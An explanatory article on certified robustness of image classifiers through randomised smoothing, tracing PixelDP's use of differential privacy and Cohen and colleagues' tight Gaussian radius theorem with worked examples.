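# Certified adversarial robustness through randomised smoothing, and its connection to differential privacy

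## What would a guarantee against adversarial examples say, and what does differential privacy promise?

Randomised smoothing is a technique for building classifiers, mostly of images, whose output provably stays the same under small changes to the input. It starts from an ordinary model, usually a neural network, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier runs this model on many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise added, and returns the label that the model gives most often. A formula converts this vote into a certified radius, the distance within which no change to the input can alter the label, and a more lopsided vote gives a larger radius.

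Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, derived the first formula of this kind from differential privacy, a theory that computer scientists had developed to protect the people whose records make up a database. Differential privacy guards against an observer who wants to work out what went into a computation, whereas an attacker using adversarial examples wants to change what a model puts out, so it is not obvious that the same mathematics should work against both.

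### Adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input is a list of numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. This research often uses two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as frog and lorry, and its images are 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a point with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. ImageNet has photographs in a thousand classes, and at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels each one has 150,528 coordinates. Researchers usually rescale the colour values from the 0 to 255 range used in image files to a range of 0 to 1. A neural network computes a score for every label from these coordinates and predicts the label with the highest score.

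An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model's prediction changes. In *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) require that the altered input lie within some small distance of the original and that the model give the two different labels. They illustrate this with a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after the addition of noise too faint to see. They also give the example of a stop sign with a few stickers on it. The stickers are visible and drivers would still read the sign correctly, but image classifiers have misread it.

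An attacker who knows the model can find such a change systematically. The gradient of the network's error with respect to the input gives, for each coordinate, the direction in which a small change increases the error. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every coordinate by the same small amount in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, and after each one it brings the image back within the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. An attacker who knows the network's architecture and all its weights is called a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. This restriction is more realistic but only a modest obstacle. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that recent black-box methods typically need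 fewer than 1,000 queries. Work on guarantees assumes a white-box attacker because a guarantee that holds against full knowledge of the model also covers attackers who know less.

What the guarantee does restrict is the size of the change. Write x for the original input and v for the change, so that the model receives x + v. (Papers on robustness usually write δ for the change, a letter that differential privacy uses for something else.) There are four common ways to measure v:

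- ℓ0 is the number of coordinates that change at all, by however much.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one coordinate.

Adding 0.1 to each of four coordinates gives a change of size 4 in ℓ0, 0.4 in ℓ1, 0.2 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. The set of all changes up to size r is called a ball of radius r. In two dimensions, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. Lecuyer and colleagues match the measures to physical attacks. A sticker on a sign is small in ℓ0 because it changes only a few pixels, though drastically, while a shift in the lighting is small in ℓ∞ because it changes every pixel a little.

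Most results on randomised smoothing concern changes measured in ℓ2. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples of their size. On the 0-to-255 range of an image file, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 is enough to alter one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Each figure is 255 divided by the square root of the number of values that change, with one colour value changing in each pixel. Spread evenly over all 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet picture, the same change is about two thirds of a brightness step per coordinate. Over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 picture, it is 4.6 steps. Turning one pixel from black to white changes all three colour values by the full range, so it takes an ℓ2 change of about 1.73. Painting a sticker on a large photograph takes far more.

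All of this concerns changes to the input of a trained model, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as evasion. Randomised smoothing began as a defence against evasion. In a poisoning attack, the adversary instead tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. In a backdoor attack, the adversary does both, planting a pattern in some training examples and then adding the same pattern to a test input to trigger the error. In a privacy attack, the adversary leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and tries to extract information from it, such as whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

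Real attackers often use cruder methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none seemed to have computed a gradient. Some of those edits are very large by any of the four measures, so a guarantee for a small ball does not cover them.

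### Why passing the known attacks was not enough

In 2013, two groups independently showed how to compute adversarial examples with gradients. For several years afterwards, researchers usually tested a proposed defence by training a model with it, running the published attacks and reporting that they failed. New attacks then tended to break these defences. Lecuyer and colleagues recall that defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network on its own softened outputs, looked strong until a new attack broke it. They also recall that other researchers had argued that adversarial examples would hardly matter outside the laboratory, because a moving camera rotates and rescales whatever it sees, until someone built examples that still worked after rotation and rescaling. Vassilev and colleagues list one paper that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented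 thirteen defences.

A model is robust at x if *no* change within the ball alters the label, and the ball contains more points than anyone can try. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the attack may have searched poorly. Many defences turned out to hinder the search. Some, for example, scrambled the gradient, so attacks that followed it missed adversarial examples that were still there. A later attack approximated the gradient and found them.

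Adversarial training is a purely empirical defence that generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the data with their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues list it as one of three approaches that have proved resilient, along with randomised smoothing and formal verification. But Cohen and colleagues point out that even with adversarial training, it is typically impossible to tell whether a given prediction is truly robust. Researchers can report only that a particular attack failed to find an adversarial example.

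### Certificates

A certificate is a proof about one input x that, for every change v of size less than r, the classifier gives x + v the same label as x. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it does not depend on how the attacker finds v.

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the task as an optimisation problem. The problem is to find the smallest margin, anywhere in the ball, between the score of the correct label and the score of a rival label. If the smallest margin is above zero for every rival, no change in the ball can alter the prediction. A method that solves the problem exactly is complete, meaning that it declines to certify an input only when an adversarial example exists. A method that computes only a lower bound on the margin is usually incomplete, and may decline to certify an input that is robust. A certificate is worth having because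 the method is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example in the ball. Some methods are sound with certainty, while those that rely on random sampling, including randomised smoothing, are sound with a probability the user sets in advance, such as 99.9%.

Incomplete methods are somewhat less useful, but researchers accept them because complete verification takes so much computation. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, complete verification is NP-complete, meaning that every known method needs time that can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Li and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would certify. Incomplete methods often work through the network layer by layer,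 keeping at each layer a region guaranteed to contain every value a changed input could produce. When Cohen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and no method that analysed the network itself had handled one good enough for ImageNet.

A certifier's program can also be unsound even when the theorem behind it holds. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, and reports soundness faults in earlier certifiers, some in the design and some in the code.

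A certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same within a given radius of an input, but not that the prediction is correct. A classifier that labels every picture "frog" is robust at every radius, but it is correct on only a tenth of CIFAR-10 test images. The standard measure is therefore certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r.

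Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and 600 of those are certified at a radius of 0.5. Its certified accuracy at that radius is 60%. If the best available attack flips 250 of the 900 using changes smaller than 0.5, at most 650 images can be robust, so the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 65%. Attacks overestimate robustness and certificates underestimate it, and Li and colleagues treat them as upper and lower bounds on the same quantity. When the gap between the bounds is wide, we can't tell whether the model is fragile or the proof is weak.

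### Noise, and how to measure it

Randomised smoothing can be applied to large networks because it doesn't analyse their internals and uses only how often the base classifier predicts each class when noise is added to the input. The noise is usually Gaussian, drawn independently for each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise level. The function Φ and its inverse convert between distances and probabilities under this noise. Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, is at most t, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

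The noise has a much greater ℓ2 length than the changes it protects against. With d coordinates, its length is close to σ times the square root of d, which is about 194 for σ = 0.5 on an ImageNet picture, while the certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one. Comparing lengths overstates the effect of the noise, though, because an attacker's change points in a single direction. Along any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only σ, however many coordinates there are, so in this example a change of length 1 is twice the standard deviation of the noise in its direction.

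### What differential privacy promises

Statisticians had a different reason to add noise. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) traces it to the failure of anonymisation. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees with names and addresses removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter roll of the city of Cambridge for $20 and looked for the governor, William Weld. Six people on the roll shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode, so these three details were enough to identify his medical file in the released data.

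Publishing only totals and averages does not solve this. In another of Fioretto and colleagues' examples, a company with 25 employees announces an average salary of $500,000. It then hires Rick and updates the average to $505,000. Anyone can now compute 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 and learn that Rick earns $630,000, although neither average reveals his salary on its own. Fioretto and colleagues conclude that no exact, deterministic release method can give the protection they want, and that randomness is essential.

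Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes the promise precise. Call two databases neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M, which takes a database and returns some output, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every pair of neighbours D and D′, and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Since the inequality must hold with D and D′ in either order, neither database can make any outcome much more likely than the other does. The parameter ε limits the ratio of the two probabilities to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. The parameter δ is an allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit. It has to be very small, because a procedure that publishes the whole database with probability δ, and otherwise nothing, satisfies the definition.

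A count is the simplest case. A hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain illness. Without Anna's record the number is 120, and with it 121. The sensitivity of a query is the most that its answer can differ between neighbouring databases, and for a count it is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds noise with density proportional to e^(−|y|/b), where b is the sensitivity divided by ε. For ε = 0.5 that makes b = 2. Now compare how likely a published value z is in the two cases. The ratio of the densities is

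e^(−|z − 121|/2) / e^(−|z − 120|/2) = e^((|z − 120| − |z − 121|)/2) ≤ e^(1/2) ≈ 1.65,

because the distances from z to 120 and to 121 never differ by more than 1. Someone who knew every other record, and thought it an even chance that Anna was the 121st case, could end up at most about 62% sure. The hospital pays with some accuracy, but not much: the published figure is within 6 of the truth about 95% of the time, and that error does not grow with the number of patients.

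The Gaussian mechanism adds normal noise instead, and its guarantee needs a nonzero δ. For the same count, the logarithm of the density ratio at z is (z − 120.5)/σ², which has no upper limit as z grows. The ratio therefore exceeds any fixed bound far enough into the tail, and δ has to cover the chance of landing there. A standard formula for ε below 1 sets σ to the sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, that gives σ ≈ 9.7. The ratio then exceeds e^0.5 only for values of z above 167, which come up less than once in a million draws even when the true count is 121. That probability is well below δ, so the formula adds more noise than the guarantee requires.

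Laplace noise is the better choice for a single number, but Gaussian noise can be better for a list of numbers, because it depends on ℓ2 sensitivity rather than ℓ1. If one record can shift each of 100 published figures by 1, the ℓ1 sensitivity is 100 and the ℓ2 sensitivity is only 10.

Three properties follow from the definition. The first is post-processing, which means that computing something from the output, without using the data again, cannot weaken the guarantee. This holds because, for any function h, h(M(D)) lands in S exactly when M(D) lands in the set of outputs that h maps into S, and the definition already covers that set.

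Group privacy covers databases that differ in several records. If k records are changed one at a time, each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so with δ = 0 the total factor is at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.5, this factor is up to 4.5 for a family of three and above 22,000 for twenty people, which is almost no protection. A nonzero δ also grows, to k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. Composition covers repeated releases from the same data, for which the values of ε add up, and so do those of δ. The guarantee has to weaken with each release because anyone who could collect enough independent noisy answers to the same question could average the noise away.

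Differential privacy limits only the difference that one person's record makes to the result of an analysis, which is a narrower promise than the word "privacy" suggests. A 2023 draft of NIST's guidance used the made-up finding that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. An analyst could reach that conclusion with or without any particular Joe's data, and could then guess what he drinks. Differential privacy does not prevent that guess. The final version of the guidance, Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, is largely about how to judge claims of differential privacy in practice.

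### Two limits on the effect of a small change

The definition of differential privacy doesn't require a database to be about people. Lecuyer and colleagues noticed that an image can be treated as a database in which each pixel is a record. Two images that differ in one pixel are then neighbours, and a differentially private procedure must give them nearly the same distribution of outputs. The definition also works with other distances, so neighbours can be two images within a fixed ℓ2 distance of each other. Work on adversarial examples already describes the changes an attacker may make in this way. Machine-learning researchers had previously used differential privacy mainly to protect training data, for instance by adding noise to each step of training. Lecuyer and colleagues applied it to the single input that a trained model is about to classify, even though its pixels don't need to be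 secret.

Both promises limit how much a small change to the input can affect the output. Differential privacy bounds how much the output probabilities can differ between any two neighbouring inputs, but allows the output itself to vary from one run to the next. A robustness certificate applies to one input and requires that its label not change at all. If a noisy classifier answers "stop sign" 51% of the time and "yield sign" 49%, a very small shift in the probabilities is enough to reverse the majority, while at 95% to 5% the shift must be much larger.

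## How does a privacy guarantee become a robustness guarantee?

Lecuyer and colleagues posted their method, PixelDP (pixel-level differential privacy), in 2018 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. PixelDP treats the image as the database and counts two images as neighbours if they lie within a chosen distance L of each other. Its noise gives neighbours similar output distributions, and two short inequalities then turn this similarity into a guarantee that the label cannot change.

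### From stable scores to a stable label

Given an image x, the noisy network outputs A(x), which contains a score between 0 and 1 for each label. The scores vary because each run draws fresh noise. A_k(x) is the score of label k, and E[A_k(x)] is its average over the noise. PixelDP predicts the label with the highest average score.

Suppose that A is (ε, δ)-differentially private for images within distance L, and let x′ = x + v be any altered image in that range. The first inequality limits how far an average score can move:

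E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_k(x′)] + δ.

The proof uses the fact that the average of a score A_k(x) between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve P[A_k(x) > t] as t runs from 0 to 1. For each t, "the score exceeds t" describes a set of possible outputs, so the definition of differential privacy gives P[A_k(x) > t] ≤ e^ε · P[A_k(x′) > t] + δ. Integrating over t turns both probabilities back into averages and leaves δ unchanged, because the interval has length 1. If scores could go up to 10, the last term would be 10δ. An earlier version of the paper also stated the inequality for averages when outputs can be negative, where it is wrong, but Lecuyer and colleagues note that this did not affect the classification results.

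Now let k be the top label at x and i any rival. An attacker has to pull k down, push i up, or do some of each. Rearranging the inequality gives a floor under the top label's new score:

E[A_k(x′)] ≥ (E[A_k(x)] − δ) / e^ε.

Swapping x and x′ gives a ceiling over the rival's:

E[A_i(x′)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ.

If the floor is above the ceiling, k still wins at x′. Multiplying both sides by e^ε and collecting terms gives the robustness condition, in which the maximum runs over all labels other than k:

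E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

The factor e^ε appears twice because the top score may fall by that factor while the rival score rises by the same factor. The condition uses only the scores at the original image, so checking it once covers every altered image within L.

Suppose ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, and that "stop sign" averages 0.70 and the runner-up, "yield sign", 0.20. No attack within L can push "stop sign" below (0.70 − 0.05)/1.649 ≈ 0.394 or lift "yield sign" above 1.649 × 0.20 + 0.05 ≈ 0.380, so the prediction is safe. If "stop sign" averages 0.65 instead, its lower bound drops to 0.364, which is below 0.380. This argument then can't rule out an adversarial example, though there may not be one.

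The certificate holds with certainty if the network's average scores are known exactly, even though people in privacy work often read δ as the chance that the protection fails. The prediction depends on an average of scores between 0 and 1, so outcomes with a total probability of δ can move that average by at most δ. The term (1 + e^ε)δ in the robustness condition fully accounts for this worst case. In practice, nobody can compute the averages of a large network exactly, so PixelDP has to estimate them by sampling, which introduces uncertainty.

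### A radius from actual numbers

The simplest way to make a network private in this sense is to add Gaussian noise to the image itself. Two images at ℓ2 distance r differ by exactly r before the noise, so the formula for the Gaussian mechanism asks for σ = r · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, with ε at most 1. Whatever the network computes from the noisy image is post-processing and keeps the guarantee. Solving for r gives

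r = σε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

A larger δ allows a larger radius, but the robustness condition limits how large δ can be. Cohen and colleagues combine these two constraints into a single expression for PixelDP's radius, written in terms of votes instead of scores. If the base classifier returns one label per run, that label scores 1 and all others score 0, so the two highest average scores are the top-label probability p_A and the runner-up probability p_B.

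Let σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, and take ε = 1. Since e² ≈ 7.389 and 1 + e ≈ 3.718, the condition reads

0.99 > 7.389 × 0.01 + 3.718δ,

so δ must stay below 0.9161/3.718 ≈ 0.2464. Then ln(1.25/0.2464) ≈ 1.624, the square root of twice that is about 1.802, and r ≈ 0.5/1.802 ≈ 0.277. On the scale of an image file, an attacker with that budget could change one colour value by about 71 steps out of 255.

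Setting δ ≈ 0.25 gives the largest certified radius. This value would be unacceptable for privacy, because it would allow a hospital to publish its whole database about one time in four.

Even a unanimous vote, with p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, would raise the radius only to 0.285, because the Gaussian formula holds only for ε up to 1. Lowering ε shrinks the radius (ε = 0.5 gives 0.159). For the original numbers, the later analysis by Cohen and colleagues certifies a radius of 1.16, about four times as large, with the same classifier and noise.

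### Where the noise can go

PixelDP can also add its noise inside the network. If g is the first part of the network and h is the rest, the network normally computes h(g(x)). PixelDP adds noise Z between the two parts and computes h(g(x) + Z). The sensitivity of g is the largest factor, Δ, by which g can stretch the distance between two inputs. Two images at distance L are therefore at most ΔL apart when the noise is added, and the noise has to grow in proportion to that distance. h can be any function, as long as it depends on the image only through g(x) + Z. A skip connection, which carries earlier values past some layers, would break the guarantee if it bypassed the noise.

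The sensitivity Δ is 1 when the noise is added to the image. When the noise is added after a first linear layer, such as a convolution, Δ is a norm of that layer's weight matrix. This norm is the largest singular value for ℓ2 changes and Gaussian noise, and the largest sum of absolute weights in any column for ℓ1 changes and Laplace noise. For noise added deeper in the network, one can multiply the factors of successive layers, but the resulting bound gets looser with each layer, and Lecuyer and colleagues found that common components such as batch normalisation are incompatible with this approach. They therefore recommend adding the noise early.

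During training, a network can double the weights before the noise and halve those after it, which leaves its output without noise unchanged but halves the noise relative to the signal. Unconstrained training moves in this direction and voids the guarantee. PixelDP therefore rescales or projects the weights before the noise throughout training to keep their sensitivity fixed, usually at 1. The proof needs noise only at prediction time, but the network also has to train with it, because networks trained without noise had almost no certified accuracy.

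The position of the noise also matters in transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers with one linear layer (the patch embedding), then passes the lists through attention layers that mix information between patches. Standard attention has no finite stretch factor over all possible inputs. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore added the noise right after the patch embedding. When they moved it behind the first attention layer, accuracy on a set of house-number photographs stayed at the noise-free level however much noise they added. The model had learned to absorb the noise during training, and without a bound on the sensitivity, they could not certify its robustness.

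A valid bound on sensitivity can be loose enough to reduce accuracy. PixelDP's rule for Laplace noise after a convolution adds up all the weights that belong to one colour channel. In a patch embedding the patches don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only a small share of those weights. In one trained network, Yan and colleagues found that the rule overstated the sensitivity by a factor of 14. Holding the overstated figure at 1 shrinks the signal so much that the noise overwhelms it. At the lowest noise setting, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.9% with PixelDP's rule and 70.8% with the exact sensitivity, with nothing else changed.

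### The auto-encoder in front of ImageNet

To avoid retraining an ImageNet classifier from scratch, Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, with Gaussian noise after its first convolution. They placed it in front of Inception-v3, a pretrained 48-layer classifier released by Google, and fine-tuned the classifier for 20,000 steps with the auto-encoder's weights frozen. All 48 layers count as post-processing, so the guarantee can be proved without analysing them.

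PixelDP could reach this scale because it needs a sensitivity bound for one layer only.

Yan and colleagues tested the separation by putting the same kind of auto-encoder before two different classifiers. At L = 0.1, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 73.7% for Inception-v3 and from 81.1% to 77.0% for ViT-Base, a newer transformer. At L = 1, accuracy fell by 27.0 and 29.3 points respectively. ViT-Base remained more accurate at both settings, so a better classifier can replace an older one behind the same noisy auto-encoder without a new proof. These figures come from single training runs.

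### What PixelDP achieved in 2018

The original experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 and varied L, the size of attack for which the designers set the noise. At these settings σ is about 2.5 times L. Plain accuracy, with no attack, fell as L grew:

| Noise set for | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.5% | 95.5% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
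| L = 0.1 | 68.3% | 87.0% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| L = 0.3 | 57.7% | 70.9% | 79.6% | 98.2% |
| L = 1.0 | 37.7% | 44.3% | 28.2% | 11% |

At L = 0.1 the loss was therefore 9.2 points on ImageNet and 8.5 on CIFAR-10. The main result was a certified accuracy of about 60% on both against ℓ2 changes up to 0.1. The more exact figure for ImageNet is 59% at sizes below 0.09, and the difference matters because the certified accuracy curve ends abruptly. The slides for Lecuyer and colleagues' 2019 talk list an ImageNet network with 68% plain accuracy that guarantees 63% at size 0.05 and nothing at 0.1. A noisier network guarantees 49% at 0.1 and 40% at 0.2, but its plain accuracy is 58%, so a guarantee against larger changes means more errors on ordinary images.

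A change of size 0.1 is tiny, about 25 steps out of 255 if all of it goes into one colour value.

The networks withstood actual attacks much better than their certificates guaranteed. Lecuyer and colleagues used a strong gradient attack, adapted to average out the noise, on 1,000 test images per dataset. Attacks of size 0.5 cut the undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 11%, while the PixelDP version built for L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. At size 1.5, the undefended classifier's accuracy was zero and PixelDP's was 30%. Attacks only give an upper limit on robustness, so some of the gap between measured and certified robustness may be due to a weak attack. But a better proof gives a radius of 1.16 for the worked example, which suggests that much of the gap came from the looseness of the original proof.

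On CIFAR-10, PixelDP roughly matched the accuracy of the best adversarially trained model of the time, both without an attack (87.0% against 87.3%) and under ℓ2 attacks. It did worse against ℓ∞ attacks, which the other model had been trained to resist. The sensitivity that PixelDP needs for ℓ∞ is hard to compute, and the available bounds are crude. An earlier certified defence guaranteed 91.6% accuracy on handwritten digits against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. To match this with an ℓ2 guarantee, PixelDP would have needed a radius of 2.8, the ℓ2 size of a 0.1 change to each of the 784 pixels. Its radius at 91.6% certified accuracy was 0.19.

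Training took only about 1.5% longer than usual, but certifying one image typically took 300 noisy runs, which together used 42 times the computation of a single run. About 25 runs were enough to pick a label without a certificate.

### What is private, and what isn't

Each noisy run of PixelDP hides the small difference between an image x and its neighbour. A person who sees the output of one run, but not the image, can't reliably tell which of the two was the input. They can still tell that the image shows a stop sign, which is necessary for the classifier to be useful.

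Averaging more runs weakens this protection. By the composition rule, 300 runs at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 add up to ε = 300 and δ = 15, which guarantees nothing because the bound then allows probabilities above 1. Lecuyer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't intend the averaged prediction to be differentially private. As the number of runs grows, it approaches a deterministic function of the image. The proof only needs each single run to be private, not the finished classifier.

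PixelDP does not protect the privacy of its training data. Suppose a company trains a PixelDP face classifier on photographs of its staff. The noise limits how much a small change to a new photograph can affect the scores, but nothing limits how much one employee's photograph affected the weights, so someone who obtains the model may be able to extract information about that photograph. The usual defence is DP-SGD, which clips each training example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to every training step. This limits how much the model depends on any one employee's photograph, but the model may still change its answer when an attacker alters a few pixels of a new photograph.

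*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) uses separate symbols for "privacy noise", which protects training records, and "robustness noise", which PixelDP adds at prediction time. It then derives an extra robustness bound by converting the privacy noise to the scale of the robustness noise.

A third kind of privacy concerns the person who submits the input. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health app that recommends insulin. An onlooker who sees the recommendation and knows the user's age, sex and height might work out a narrow range for the user's body mass index. DP-SGD does not address this leak, because the user's data were never in the training set. The paper's remedy reverses PixelDP's argument by deriving privacy from robustness. If a certificate shows that every input within some radius gets the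 same label, then the label alone can't reveal which of them the user submitted, apart from the small chance that the certificate is wrong. On a test task with one sensitive numerical attribute, smoothing widened the median range of values compatible with the released label from 23.50 to 29.96. The protection depends on the app releasing only the label and not the averaged scores, and it is weaker for users close to a decision boundary, because their certified radius is small.

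## What is the largest radius that Gaussian noise can guarantee?

PixelDP's proof gives a radius of 0.277 in the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that these numbers can support. By their theorem, the smoothed classifier returns the same label at x and at every x + v, as long as the ℓ2 length of v is below

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

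With only two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A, so Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the formula simplifies to r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, r = 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.163. Sampling can only provide bounds on p_A and p_B, but the theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B.

### The worst classifier for a given vote

Two labels, A and B, are enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose the base classifier returns A for a share p_A > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x, and B for the rest. If an attacker shifts the image by a vector v of length s, the noisy copies are centred on x + v, and the smoothed classifier still returns A if the base classifier returns A for more than half of them.

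We know only the base classifier's vote at x. We therefore find the lowest vote for A at x + v that any base classifier with the same vote at x could give. If that lowest vote is above one half, the real classifier's vote for A at x + v must be too.

Think of the noisy copies of x and of x + v as two clouds of points. For any point z, let t be how far z lies from x in the direction of the shift, with a minus sign if it lies on the opposite side. Dividing the density of the second cloud at z by the density of the first gives

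exp((s·t − s²/2) / σ²).

All the other coordinates cancel, so the ratio depends only on t, and it rises as t rises.

The worst classifier has to label as A a region that holds a share p_A of the first cloud and as little of the second cloud as possible. This region consists of the points where the ratio is lowest, which are those where t is below some cut-off c. The classifier returns B everywhere else. Its A region is therefore a half-space, bounded by a plane at right angles to the shift.

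No other region with the same share of the first cloud gives A a lower vote at x + v than the half-space does. Any such region R leaves out part of the half-space and replaces it with a part beyond the cut-off that holds an equal share of the first cloud. The ratio is higher beyond the cut-off, so the part R gains holds at least as much of the second cloud as the part it leaves out.

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. A statistician sees one draw and has to decide which of two distributions it came from. Among tests with the same false alarm rate, the one that detects the most true cases puts a threshold on the ratio of the two densities. The worst base classifier is, in effect, the best possible test of whether the attacker has moved the image, and this parallel connects the proof to differential privacy.

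What remains is to find the cut-off and the shift. In the first cloud, t is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the share below c is Φ(c/σ). Setting this equal to p_A gives c = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the second cloud, t has mean s, so the share below c is

Φ((c − s)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ).

This exceeds one half exactly when s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius in the theorem. In the example, A keeps at least 91% of the vote after a shift of 0.5 and at least 63% after a shift of 1. At a shift of 1.163, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so the theorem no longer certifies A.

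With more than two labels, the same argument also gives an upper bound on the vote for each other label. For any base classifier, the runner-up's vote is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s/σ), and the lower bound on A's vote stays above this as long as s is below r. Knowing p_B helps most when the wrong votes are spread over many labels. If A has 60% of the vote and the runner-up only 10%, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.38, while p_A alone would give 0.13. If A has 40% and the runner-up 10%, the radius is still 0.26, although A doesn't have a majority.

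### Why no larger radius is possible

The half-space classifier is a possible base classifier. It produces exactly the observed vote at x, and its smoothed version changes label as soon as a shift towards the plane exceeds r. Someone who knows only p_A and p_B can't rule out that the network behaves like this, so any larger guaranteed radius would be wrong for some network. The plane can face any direction, so Cohen and colleagues also show that the theorem is "tight" in the sense that no set of changes extending beyond the ball can be certified from these two numbers.

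The guarantee also needs no assumption about the network, because the worst-case search covered all functions, including random ones and ones that no network could compute.

If a two-label classifier's boundary is a flat plane, smoothing doesn't change its predictions, and the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary at every noise level. If x lies 1.163 from the plane, A gets 99% of the vote at σ = 0.5 and 88% at σ = 1, and the formula gives a radius of 1.163 in both cases. So although the formula multiplies by σ, more noise enlarges the radius only if A's vote falls by less than it would near a flat boundary.

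As the vote approaches unanimity, the radius grows without limit, whereas PixelDP's radius never exceeds 0.285. Gaussian noise can move an input to any point in space, so a unanimous vote for A means that the classifier returns A almost everywhere.

The number of coordinates doesn't appear in the formula either. A fixed ℓ2 radius spreads over more pixels at higher resolution, but Cohen and colleagues show that the certified radius can grow to compensate. They double the height and width of an image and use a new base classifier that averages each two-by-two block of pixels and passes the result to the old one. Averaging four independent draws halves the noise's standard deviation, so the new classifier tolerates twice the noise level with the same votes, and its radius doubles. A change that looks the same now covers four times as many pixels and has twice the ℓ2 length, so the doubled radius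 covers the same visible changes as before.

### The same theorem as a speed limit

Write q(x) for the smoothed score of label A, meaning its average score over the noise at x. The floor from the proof then reads

Φ⁻¹(q(x + v)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(q(x)) − s/σ.

Swapping x and x + v gives the matching upper limit. So Φ⁻¹(q) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, meaning it can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, in any direction and for any base classifier. Two groups published this version shortly after the original theorem, and it covers scores between 0 and 1 as well as votes.

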